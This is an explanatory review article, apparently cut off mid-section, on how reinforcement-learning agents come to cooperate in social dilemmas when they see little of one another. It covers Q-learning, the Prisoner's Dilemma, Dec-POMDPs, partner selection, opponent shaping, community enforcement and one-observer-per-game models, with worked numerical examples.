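# How reinforcement learning agents cooperate when they see little of one another, and what ant colonies and swarms can explain

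## What can a learning agent know about its peers?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, collects rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents in a shared environment. Much of the research is about when such agents cooperate, given that each pursues its own reward and no central controller directs them. The answer depends partly on how much an agent can find out about the others, its peers.

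*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, compares two groups of 30 agents, one with global information and one with local information. In every round, each agent picks a partner, and the two play a short game in which each either cooperates or defects. With global information, every agent knows the latest move of all 29 others before it picks, while with local information it remembers only the last move that each partner made against it. Each round has 30 two-player games, so an agent plays two on average. Compared with the 29 fresh records an agent has each round under global information, an agent with local information therefore has about two. Its other records are as old as its last meeting with the agent in question, and it knows nothing about agents it has never met.

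### Learning from reward

The agents in both groups use Q-learning, on which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds all the value-based methods in the text. The agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of a situation, or state $s$, and an action $a$. The number $Q(s,a)$ is its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it works out what the new evidence is worth, $G$, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

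$$G = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,G$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is its next state, and the maximum over the actions $b$ available there is its estimate of the best it can do from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the number.

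Suppose an agent meets a partner whose last recorded move was to cooperate. The agent also cooperates, which has a value of 2 in its table. It receives a payoff of 3, and the partner cooperates again, so the next state is the same. The highest value for that state is 4, for defecting. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the new evidence gives an estimate of $3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$. This is 3 more than the old estimate, and the agent moves a tenth of the way, from 2 to 2.3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but it sometimes picks at random (1 per cent of the time in the main experiments of Leung and colleagues), because it can't correct the value of an action it never tries.

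Observing more peers gives an agent more information but also makes its learning problem larger. When playing the game, the agent needs a value table with only four entries, one for each combination of the partner's two possible last moves and its own two actions. When choosing a partner, its state is the list of last moves of all 29 other agents, which can take $2^{29}$ forms, or about 537 million. No agent could visit them all, so a neural network estimates the values instead of a table.

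### Knowing what to do and wanting to do it

The short game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell below, the agent's own payoff comes first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. Yet two cooperators earn 6 between them, while two defectors earn only 2. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates always gives up 1 point so that its partner gets 3 more. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

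Suppose two robots meet in a narrow tunnel with a passing bay. If one drives on and the other pulls into the bay, both get through and each earns 1. If both drive on, they block each other, and if both pull in, neither moves on. In either case, each earns 0. This is a coordination problem, in which agents are rewarded for the same outcome but must choose the same action or different ones to reach it.

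Suppose the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating earns $3p$ on average and defecting earns $4p + (1-p) = 3p + 1$. Defecting earns 1 more for every value of $p$, so in a single game no evidence about the partner can change which action is better. In the tunnel, suppose the other robot drives on with probability $q$. Driving on earns $1-q$ on average and pulling in earns $q$, so the better action changes as $q$ passes one half, and evidence about the other robot can change the best choice. A lamp that shows green at one end of the tunnel and red at the other would solve the problem, even if it showed nothing about either robot, since each does best to obey it when the other does. The same lamp would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because even an agent that knows for certain that its partner will cooperate can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

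So a cue can solve a coordination problem without solving a social dilemma. Any claim that a signal makes a group cooperate, whether of ants or software agents, needs checking against this distinction.

Information can still matter in a dilemma, though indirectly, when agents meet again. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous action. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round. One that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, so compared with cooperating it gains 1 once and then loses 2 every round. The loss outweighs the gain when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above one third. This works only because the partner knows what the agent did and responds to it. The partner's response lowers the total reward for defecting, which the lamp could not do.

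### Seeing part of the world

Agents outside a simulation seldom see the full state of the world, which includes what other agents do. This limitation is called partial observability. Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which hunters on a grid chase randomly moving prey. Each hunter observes only the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited field of view. When no prey is in range, the hunter gets a single default observation that stands for "nothing in sight". In the basic version, hunters do not observe one another.

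Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, distinguish state uncertainty, which is not knowing the current state of the environment, from strategic uncertainty, which is not knowing what others will do. Chance events in the environment add a further kind. A hunter whose prey is out of range faces state uncertainty. A robot in a well-lit tunnel that cannot tell whether another robot will drive on faces strategic uncertainty, and a better camera would not help it. The agents in the paper run Q-learning on whatever they observe as if it were the true state, without an elaborate model of what is hidden.

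The standard formal model of a team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In plain words, the world is in some state that nobody need see in full. All agents act at the same moment, each on the strength of what it has seen and done so far. Their actions together move the world to a new state, each agent receives its own glimpse of that state, and the whole team receives one common reward. In symbols, following Amato, it has nine parts:

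- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents and $\mathbb{S}$ the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$.
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, the same for everyone.
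- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can observe, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, called the horizon, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor from before.

In the tunnel, the agents are the two robots, the states are their positions, the actions are driving on and pulling in, and each robot observes whatever its headlamp lights up. A robot's policy is a rule $\pi_i(h_i) = a_i$ that chooses an action based on its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations. "Decentralised" means only that this rule does not use the other robot's history.

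*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) uses the example of two robots pushing a box together to show why agents do not simply tell each other everything. Sending messages takes time that the robots could spend pushing. The paper also proves that when two or more agents have separate views, no algorithm can find the best joint policy in polynomial time, and in the worst case the search most likely takes doubly exponential time. Even a small problem has many possible policies. With two actions, two possible observations and four steps, an agent can face 15 different observation histories. A policy picks one of the two actions for each history, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ policies. Two agents have about a billion joint policies, and thirty agents have $2^{450}$, a number with 136 digits. If every agent saw the full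 state, most of the difficulty would vanish, because each could work out the same joint plan and carry out its own part.

A Dec-POMDP has one reward for the whole team, so it can model the tunnel but not the Prisoner's Dilemma. To model a dilemma, each agent needs its own reward function $R_i$, which makes the model a partially observable stochastic game. Results about Dec-POMDPs are therefore about how agents coordinate when they already share a goal.

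### Why the target moves

An independent learner updates only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This approach is simple, needs no messages and, as Amato notes, can perform well. But Q-learning's guarantee of finding the best policy, which holds for a single agent that sees the full state, assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) traces the difficulty to the fact that rewards and transitions depend on the actions of all the agents, which are all still learning. From one agent's perspective, the same action in the same situation starts to have different consequences, a problem called non-stationarity.

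The agent from the earlier example valued cooperation with a recent cooperator at 2.3. Suppose that its partner has since learnt to defect. The agent cooperates again, earns 0, and lands in the state "partner last defected", where its best estimate is, say, 1. The new evidence is $0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the estimate drops to 2.12. The rules of the game and the meaning of the table entry are the same as before, but the agent has been averaging over its partner's behaviour without seeing it, and that behaviour has changed.

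Agents that learn at the same time can fail to coordinate. Suppose both tunnel robots start by pulling in seven times out of ten. Driving on then earns 0.7 on average and pulling in earns 0.3, so both learn to drive on and they block each other. Now driving on earns nothing, so both learn to pull in, and the cycle can repeat. Chance differences between the robots may break the cycle, but the update rule does not guarantee it. Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and to what. One remedy is to let one agent learn at a time while the others keep their policies fixed, but the agents must then coordinate on whose turn it is to learn.

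Even perfect estimates can leave the robots stuck. If each has learnt that driving on and pulling in can both be part of a best outcome, it values the two actions equally. The robots may then choose actions that clash, because neither robot's table records which of its actions goes with which of the other's.

Non-stationarity also makes old knowledge less reliable. In the group with local information, a record from forty rounds ago shows how a partner behaved then, but the partner has kept learning since.

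### Peer cues, from richest to poorest

A peer cue is any limited evidence about other agents. The kinds below are listed roughly in order of how precisely an agent could infer from them what a particular peer did, though a fresh trace may be more informative than a stale report. A less detailed cue can also be more useful, as with the tunnel lamp, which carries no detail at all.

At the upper limit, called global information, an agent knows the latest action of every possible partner. Flatmates have this when a chart on the fridge shows whether each of them did their last turn at the washing-up.

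An agent may also see some interactions between its peers. It learns something about the agents it watches, but nothing about the rest. In the model of Leung and colleagues, one randomly chosen agent watches each game and remembers both moves.

When an agent uses reports and reputations, it relies on what others have seen. A report can be purely factual, but a reputation includes a judgement. In the model from *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), observers rate a donor good or bad according to a social norm, a rule that considers what the donor did and the recipient's reputation. If a donor refuses to help someone with a bad reputation, observers rate the donor bad under a norm called Image Score but good under one called Stern Judging. Someone who hears only "bad" and does not know the norm cannot tell what the donor did.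 Observers who judge privately may also disagree about the same donor until gossip brings their opinions together.

An agent can learn about its peers from the traces they leave in the environment, even if they did not mean to communicate. A path worn across a lawn shows roughly how many people have walked there, but not who they were. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, a term biologists use for the way insects guide one another by changing their surroundings.

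A group-level signal leaves out agents' locations as well as their names. Tenants who receive one heating bill for the whole building know the total and little else. If a signal shows only that 20 of 30 agents cooperated, an agent that cooperated knows that ten of its 29 peers defected but not which ten, and there are about 20 million possible combinations. Game theorists call it imperfect monitoring when players get only a noisy signal of one another's actions. The monitoring is public if all players see the same signal, as with the heating bill, and private if each sees a different one, as with chance sightings.

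The least an agent can observe is its own reward, as when a driver knows only how long the journey took. How much it can infer about its peers from that depends on the game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four different payoffs, so an agent that knows the payoff table can work out its partner's move from its own score. If it cooperated, a 3 means that the partner cooperated and a 0 means that the partner defected. An agent can't do this when its reward depends on many agents and some luck. The driver's journey may be slow because of other drivers' choices or a burst water main. Amato describes the same confusion in learners that ignore disappointing rewards on the assumption that a teammate was experimenting. When the environment is random, they mistake a lucky draw for a result they can count on.

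## Why do models built on direct observation not explain cooperation in large groups?

The best-known explanations of cooperation among self-interested agents all rely on each agent observing something definite about particular others. An agent that plays tit-for-tat knows what its partner did last time. Agents that choose their partners can see what every candidate last did. Some newer learning methods give an agent a long record of one opponent's moves, or even the parameters of its policy. In a group of a thousand agents that meet by chance, each agent has very little of this information.

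### Meeting the same partner again

Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, asked when cooperation can emerge without a central authority. He modelled the problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played by pairs of individuals from a population. This is the setting of direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated it. An agent that plays tit-for-tat has to remember only each partner's last move, but it also has to recognise the partner and meet it again soon enough for the memory to matter.

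How soon they meet depends on the size of the group. Suppose each of $n$ agents picks one partner at random in every round. Agent A picks B with probability $1/(n-1)$, and B picks A with the same probability, so the two meet with probability $p \approx 2/(n-1)$. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because they sometimes pick each other.) Their next meeting comes one round later with probability $p$, two rounds later with probability $(1-p)p$, and so on. Each round of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor $d$. A point won or lost at the next meeting is therefore worth $w$ points now, where

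$$w = pd + p(1-p)d^2 + p(1-p)^2d^3 + \dots = \frac{pd}{1-d+pd}$$

When partners met every round, tit-for-tat made cooperation worthwhile if the discount factor was at least one third, given payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Now $w$ must be at least one third. With $d = 0.99$, the numbers are as follows.

| Agents | Average wait for the same partner (rounds) | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.5 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
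| 397 | 198 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.17 |

Setting $w$ to one third gives $n - 1 = 4d/(1-d)$, so the limit is 397 agents when $d = 0.99$ and about 4,000 when $d = 0.999$. Agents must be roughly ten times as patient for the group to be ten times as large. In the group of 1,000, each agent must also tell 999 others apart, and its record of any one of them is on average about 500 rounds old.

This limit favours direct reciprocity, because it assumes that the partners already play tit-for-tat and that the agent knows what it will lose by defecting. Cooperation among learning agents breaks down in much smaller groups. When Leung and colleagues restricted 30 agents to their own direct experience, fewer than 20 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation, even though the agents could choose their partners, which should have made it easier to return to a cooperator. The share rose above 40 per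 cent when both members of a pair updated their partner-selection values after a game, instead of only the one that had chosen the other.

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) varied the number of possible partners directly by placing 32 agents on graphs and letting each play only with its neighbours. The agents used Q-learning with neural networks and saw their current opponent's last move. The researchers generated 100 graphs of each of three types and ran each for 100,000 rounds. In graphs that link every pair of agents with the same probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent.

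With six neighbours, a given pair meets in about one round in three, so $w$ is above 0.9. Reciprocity requires a $w$ of only 0.2 under the payoffs in this experiment. The agents defected even though reciprocity would have benefited them. One reason may be that they could not see who their opponent was, so they could not track each neighbour's behaviour separately.

Results from another set of graphs suggest that the meeting rate is only part of the explanation. Son and colleagues started from a ring-like graph in which each agent had four neighbours, then rewired some links at random. Rewiring keeps the number of links the same but creates shortcuts across the group. Mutual defection rose with rewiring. It stayed below 60 per cent where the average shortest path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, and went above 90 per cent where it was shorter than 3. Defection probably spreads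 more easily when a few steps connect everyone.

### Choosing a partner by its record

If agents can choose whom to play with, a cooperator can look for a good partner instead of relying on chance. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) tested this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using independent Q-learners and the same payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. They illustrate the results with a society of 20 agents. At the start of a round, each agent sees the latest move of all 19 others and picks a partner, who cannot refuse. The two then play, each having seen the other's latest move. The only reward for choosing a good partner comes from the game that follows.

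Over 14 runs, the agents at first chose partners badly, so a good record brought no benefit and they learnt to defect. By about 2,500 episodes they had learnt to pick recent cooperators, but mainly to exploit them. Cooperators now got more games, however, some of them with other cooperators. After about 5,000 episodes, agents increasingly answered a defector with defection, and exploitation fell. By 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of the agents picked as partners had cooperated in their last game. After 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games were mutually cooperative. With random pairing, the agents quickly learnt to defect and never learnt to cooperate during the simulation.

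Anastassacos and colleagues call the strategy that became dominant "tit-for-tat". Strictly, it is closer to indirect reciprocity, because in a group of 20 an agent usually copies a move that its partner made against someone else. It also has the weakness of the Image Score norm. When an agent punishes a defector, its own latest move becomes a defection, so others pick it less often in the next round. During one stage of learning, agents that always cooperated earned the most because they avoided the losses that come from punishing, although the society needed punishers to keep defectors in check.

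The number of records agents need grows quickly with the size of the group. Twenty agents that all observe one another need 380 up-to-date records in every round, while a thousand need 999,000. More information can also reduce cooperation. Son and colleagues added partner selection to their own model, with all 32 agents available to one another, and told some agents the identity of their opponent. With a one-move history, this cut mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent. They found that defecting agents used the identities to find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. With histories of five or ten moves, cooperation was above 50 per cent and no longer significantly different from the runs without identities.

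Partner selection does not strictly require global information. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) refers to work in which agents learn selection rules with no prior information about their opponents. According to the same paper, researchers commonly find that selection helps when it makes cooperative agents meet more often or stay together longer. The meeting-rate formula explains why. If two agents can stay together for as long as both cooperate, $p$ is close to 1 however large the group is, and $w$ is close to $d$. Each agent then needs to watch only its current partner, but it must be able to keep that partner, which agents that meet briefly and move on cannot do.

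### Learning how the other agent learns

An independent learner ignores the effect of its own behaviour on what the other agents learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes this effect into account. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be the total rewards that the agents can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1$ while treating $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

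$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is the opponent's next learning step, and $\eta$ is the step size. The agent can influence this step because it depends on $\theta^1$. If the agent starts to answer defection with defection, the step moves the opponent towards cooperation, and the LOLA agent counts this as a benefit of retaliating.

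In 50 training runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients, LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, against 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners. Their average reward per step was −1.06, against −1.98 for the ordinary learners. Constant mutual cooperation gives −1 and constant mutual defection gives −2. But each LOLA agent needs the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also let agents estimate these from the opponent's moves, and tested both kinds of agent in a game where two agents collect coins of two colours and each is penalised when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents with access to the parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those that estimated them about 60 per cent.

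Later methods do not need the other player's parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an agent reads a record of play over many episodes, which contains traces of how the other player is learning. Against an ordinary learner, the agent learns extortion, which makes the other player cooperate while the extorter takes the larger share. When two agents that have learnt extortion meet, they push each other into cooperating. Learning-aware agents reached cooperation when they trained in a pool that included ordinary learners, but stayed in mutual defection when they trained only with each other. Without ordinary learners in the pool, they could no longer watch another player learn, so they could not learn from experience how unconditional defection would reduce their later rewards.

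Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result with simpler training. Their agents are neural networks that read the history of the current game and adapt as they play without changing their weights, so an agent can work out during a game what kind of opponent it has. Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents learnt to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents defected against one another instead. An agent that already knows its opponent does not need to adapt during the game, and an opponent that does not adapt cannot be pushed towards cooperation.

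In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce the learning rule itself. After training, the rule works without access to the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards. It had the highest average score in a tournament against established methods.

"Population" and "pool" here refer to the set of possible opponents, not the players in a single game, and nearly all the games have two players. The main exception is in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), whose method favours actions that benefit the other agent when the interaction so far has gone well. The paper applies this method to a game in which seven agents, each with a partial view, harvest a shared resource that they can exhaust.

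| Work | Agents in one game | What the method uses |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 2 | The opponent's payoffs and policy parameters, or an estimate of the parameters from its moves |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 2 | Both players' moves over many episodes |
| Weis and colleagues | 2 | Both players' moves in every earlier round of a 100-round game |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | Both players' moves, the agent's own rewards and its payoff table |
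| Duque and colleagues | 2, and 7 in the harvesting game | The other agents' rewards during training |

So two players is not a hard limit, but the agents in the seven-player result have information that members of an anonymous group lack. In the two-player games, all of the opponent's experience of others also comes from one agent. Among 1,000 agents that meet at random, only about one in a thousand of the opponent's games is with that agent, so the agent has almost no influence on what the opponent learns. The two would also need about 50,000 rounds to play the 100 games that Weis and colleagues allow in a single episode, and the opponent would have changed long before then.

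### Cooperation among strangers

Game theorists have shown that cooperation does not need recognisable partners, at least in theory. In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), players change partners over time, and in one example a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only its own experience. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that this works in a large population whose members cannot recognise their opponents.

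These results concern equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Under the classic folk theorem, cooperation is one of many possible equilibria when sufficiently patient players meet repeatedly. Anonymous matching is an extreme case of private monitoring because players see only their own games.

The argument rests on the spread of defection, or contagion. Suppose that chance sorts the whole group into pairs in each round.

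1. Every agent cooperates as long as it has met only cooperators. Once it has defected or met a defector, it defects against everyone from then on.
2. One agent breaks the rule and defects. It earns 4 instead of 3, and its partner becomes a defector too.
3. In the next round both of them turn their new partners into defectors. The number roughly doubles each round until defectors start to meet one another.
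4. The agent that started this now meets mostly defectors, and earns 1 a round where it would have earned 3.

On average, more than half of a group of 30 is defecting by the end of the fifth round, and more than half of a group of 1,000 by the end of the tenth. Contagion takes only about twice as long in the larger group, while the wait for a particular partner is more than thirty times as long. The threat of contagion can therefore deter defection where direct reciprocity fails. With 1,000 agents in random pairs, tit-for-tat deters a first defection only if $d$ is at least 0.998. A rough calculation with the average numbers gives a threshold of about 0.89 for contagion.

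For the punishment to work, an agent that has just met a defector must also be willing to defect in turn. It might prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would spread defection to others and hasten a collapse that will hurt it as well. A very patient agent has the most to lose from the collapse, so the patience that deters the first defection can also make an agent unwilling to punish one.

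*Lecture 16* (2023), a set of slides, breaks Ellison's answer into three steps. He first adds a random number that everyone sees at the end of each round, and shows that cooperation is then feasible however large the gain from defecting or the loss from being exploited. Some draws end the punishment and return everyone to cooperation, so it can be just severe enough to deter defection. An agent that has already met a defector has less reason to keep cooperating, because defection is spreading anyway. Ellison then shows that sufficiently patient players do not need the random number, and that the equilibria survive occasional mistakes. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) extends the approach well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma to agents that observe only their own transactions. In its construction, one side first builds trust by passing up a short-run gain from cheating.

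Under the unforgiving rule above, a single accidental defection eventually turns the whole group to defection. Ellison's version is much sturdier, and he found that it stays nearly efficient with small amounts of noise. But learning agents make many mistakes because they explore. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, an agent chose its move at random 5 per cent of the time, so 2.5 per cent of its moves were accidental defections. Twenty agents make about 40 moves a round, so there was one accidental defection per round on average. At the same rate, a group of 1,000 would have 50. Fudenberg and co-authors, who study community enforcement under noise, note that existing models cannot be used to compare it with fixed partnerships or small groups when noise is present. An agent that keeps defecting is worse than noise because it makes defection spread again each time the group returns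 to cooperation.

### Why learners do not find the equilibrium

A theorist can prove that an equilibrium exists by starting with every agent already following the right strategy. Learning agents start with other strategies and may settle into a different equilibrium, such as constant mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues note that most games of reasonable complexity have infinitely many equilibria, and that the cooperative ones in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are notoriously hard to reach through self-interested learning.

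A Q-learner that observes nothing about its partners and keeps no memory is always in the same state, so its table has one row with two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The future part of the update, $\gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$, is the same for both actions. Only the immediate payoffs differ, so the learner values defection 1 point higher however many of its partners cooperate. Even if its defections ruin the group, the resulting drop in payoffs lowers both values equally.

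Memory would help. An agent that records whether it has ever met a defector has two states, which is enough to express the contagion rule. It could then learn that defecting moves it from a state worth a lot to one worth little. But the first state is worth a lot only if nearly everyone else already follows the rule. At the start of training, agents act more or less at random, and the chance that 30 of them all cooperate in the same round is about one in a billion. An agent that tries the rule in such a group meets a defector almost at once, earns 0 and goes back to defecting.

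The experiments with random pairing are consistent with this account but do not fully test it. Anastassacos and colleagues and Son and colleagues showed each agent its opponent's latest move. Defection won in the first study and in most well-connected graphs in the second. Neither study gave agents a record of whether they had ever met a defector, so the experiments leave open whether learners with that memory could sustain community enforcement once it had started. Ordinary learners did not establish it without help, which Leung and colleagues provided by assigning one randomly chosen observer to each game.

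## How few sightings or reports of others are enough?

Agents can learn to cooperate when they see everyone's latest move, but mostly fail to when they know only their own games. Leung and colleagues looked for the least information between these extremes that still produces cooperation. Their agents learn one policy for picking a partner and another for playing the game.

The researchers first blended global information with the Local Information Model, in which agents rely on their own records. Each agent acted on global information with probability $p_G$ and on its own records otherwise. At $p_G = 0.3$, mutual cooperation settled at around 85 per cent of games. Higher values mainly made the agents learn faster, and by 0.8 the result matched that of full global information. So agents can do without full observation most of the time. But even at $p_G = 0.3$, an agent gets a complete and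 current list of everyone's moves three times in ten, which a member of a large, scattered group could never get.

### One observer per game

The Observer Model drops the list. A randomly chosen third agent watches each game and stores both players' moves, replacing whatever it had on record for them. Without observers, an agent learns two moves a round on average. With one observer per game, it learns four, because each move enters two memories instead of one. The other rows below are calculated the same way. The shares are upper limits, because an agent may see the same peer twice in a round.

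| Group | Observers per game | Moves an agent learns per round | Share of its peers | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 2 | 7% | under 20%, or over 40% if both partners update their selection policies |
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 14% | over 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 8% | about 85% |
| 50 | 2 | 6 | 12% | over 90% |

The Observer Model also lets both partners update their selection policies, but with that change alone, most games still fall short of mutual cooperation, as the first row shows. The two extra moves a round account for most of the increase in cooperation.

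Observers help sustain cooperation partly by widening an agent's choice of partners. An agent picked 4.26 different partners per episode on average with observers, and 1.5 without them. An agent that knows only its own games tends to return to a partner it has already met. If that partner starts defecting, the agent knows little about anyone else, and most agents in groups without observers end up defecting.

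The game policy chooses between two actions in each of two situations, so every agent either always cooperates, always defects, plays tit-for-tat, or plays the reverse of tit-for-tat. Leung and colleagues tracked these four types through training and found four phases.

- **Up to episode 1,000.** The types are about equally common, and the most frequent outcome is one agent exploiting another. Agents are still finding out who cooperates.
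- **Episodes 1,000 to 12,500.** Partner selection starts to work, and mutual defection drops. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players find each other, but defectors find the unconditional cooperators too. Exploitation and mutual cooperation are about equally common.
- **Episodes 12,500 to 17,000.** The number of tit-for-tat players rises, and mutual cooperation grows sharply.
- **From episode 17,000.** Tit-for-tat is the most common type, followed by unconditional cooperation, and more than 90 per cent of games end in mutual cooperation.

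Tit-for-tat players probably gain because agents can now learn of a defector's record before they play it. In the Local Information Model, a defector can cheat each new partner once before that partner knows anything about it. With observers, an agent it has never played may retaliate. Defectors then earn less and gradually shift towards cooperation. Tit-for-tat players need the unconditional cooperators as partners, and the unconditional cooperators need someone to punish defectors. Without observers, this partnership fails. At one point, 18 different agents an episode picked each unconditional cooperator, in a group that ended up mostly defectors.

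The result is sensitive to how often agents experiment. When they chose at random 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, mutual cooperation did not begin to grow until about episode 25,000. At 5 per cent they learnt faster, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent because more agents became unconditional cooperators, which left the group less able to resist defectors.

Leung and colleagues tested groups of 20 to 50, so it is unclear how far the model scales. If four moves a round are enough whatever the size of the group, one observer per game would be enough for 1,000 agents. But the drop from over 90 to about 85 per cent among 50 agents suggests that the share of peers each agent learns about matters as well. To keep that share at 12 per cent in a group of 1,000, each agent would have to learn about 122 moves a round, which takes 60 observers per game.

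These agents also have advantages that a member of a swarm lacks. An observer knows which two agents it is watching, records each move under the right agent, and can later choose either one from the whole group to play with. A robot that passes an unmarked robot in a crowd may see what it does, but can't link that behavior to a particular robot or find the same robot again.

### Fewer neighbours and shorter records

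A designer can let each agent meet the same few peers repeatedly instead of seeing a little of everyone. Agents do this on Son and colleagues' sparse graphs, whereas the team's dense random graphs mostly ended in mutual defection. They found the same pattern in graphs that grow one agent at a time, with each newcomer linking preferentially to agents that already have many links. When each newcomer made three or four links, mutual defection exceeded 80 per cent in many runs. When paths between agents averaged more than three links, as they did when each newcomer made only one link, mutual defection never rose above 60 per cent.

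Son and colleagues explain the effect of neighbourhood size by arguing that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is likely to face a different strategy in its next game, so it has shorter runs of play against any one strategy and less reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. They are right about the direction of the effect, but by the meeting-rate calculation it is too small to explain defection among agents with six neighbours. Much of that defection probably comes from how the agents learn.

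Their partner-selection experiments show more directly how information affects learning. When agents could not identify one another and saw only each opponent's last move, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. When they saw the last five or ten moves, it ended up about as common but took around 100,000 rounds to peak. A longer record helps a defector choose whom to exploit, because unconditional cooperators have almost no defections on record, whereas tit-for-tat players have some from retaliating. With only one move on record, a tit-for-tat player that has just cooperated looks like an unconditional cooperator, so a defector that picks a recent cooperator risks retaliation.

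Seeing opponents' names reduced cooperation when the record of their past moves was short. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose to play a defector, so it mostly meets the partner it picked and only has to learn to defect against that partner. Many agents choose to play a cooperator, and several of them may exploit it. If its game policy sees only the opponent's last move, it faces two situations, and what it learns from one defector applies to all. If the policy also sees which of 31 opponents it faces, there are 62 situations, and the agent may have to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. In runs with names and short records, mutual cooperation rose to about 40 per cent early on, then fell to 20 per cent and kept declining. Longer records removed most of the harm, because agents then relied less on the name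 and more on what the opponent had done.

In the Observer Model, agents use names to pick a partner, but the four-entry game table does not include names. This may partly explain why four sightings a round are enough.

### When observers judge for themselves

A sighting informs only the agent that was there, but a reputation can sum up many sightings in one label and reach agents that saw none of them, so each agent may need even fewer sightings of its own. Much of the theory of indirect reciprocity assumes that everyone agrees on the labels, as they would if a central authority assigned them. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight norms, now known as the leading eight, that can sustain full cooperation under this assumption.

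Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In each round of their model, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that a recipient gains a larger amount. Every other member of the group sees the decision with some probability, and anyone who sees it may misread it. Each member keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad.

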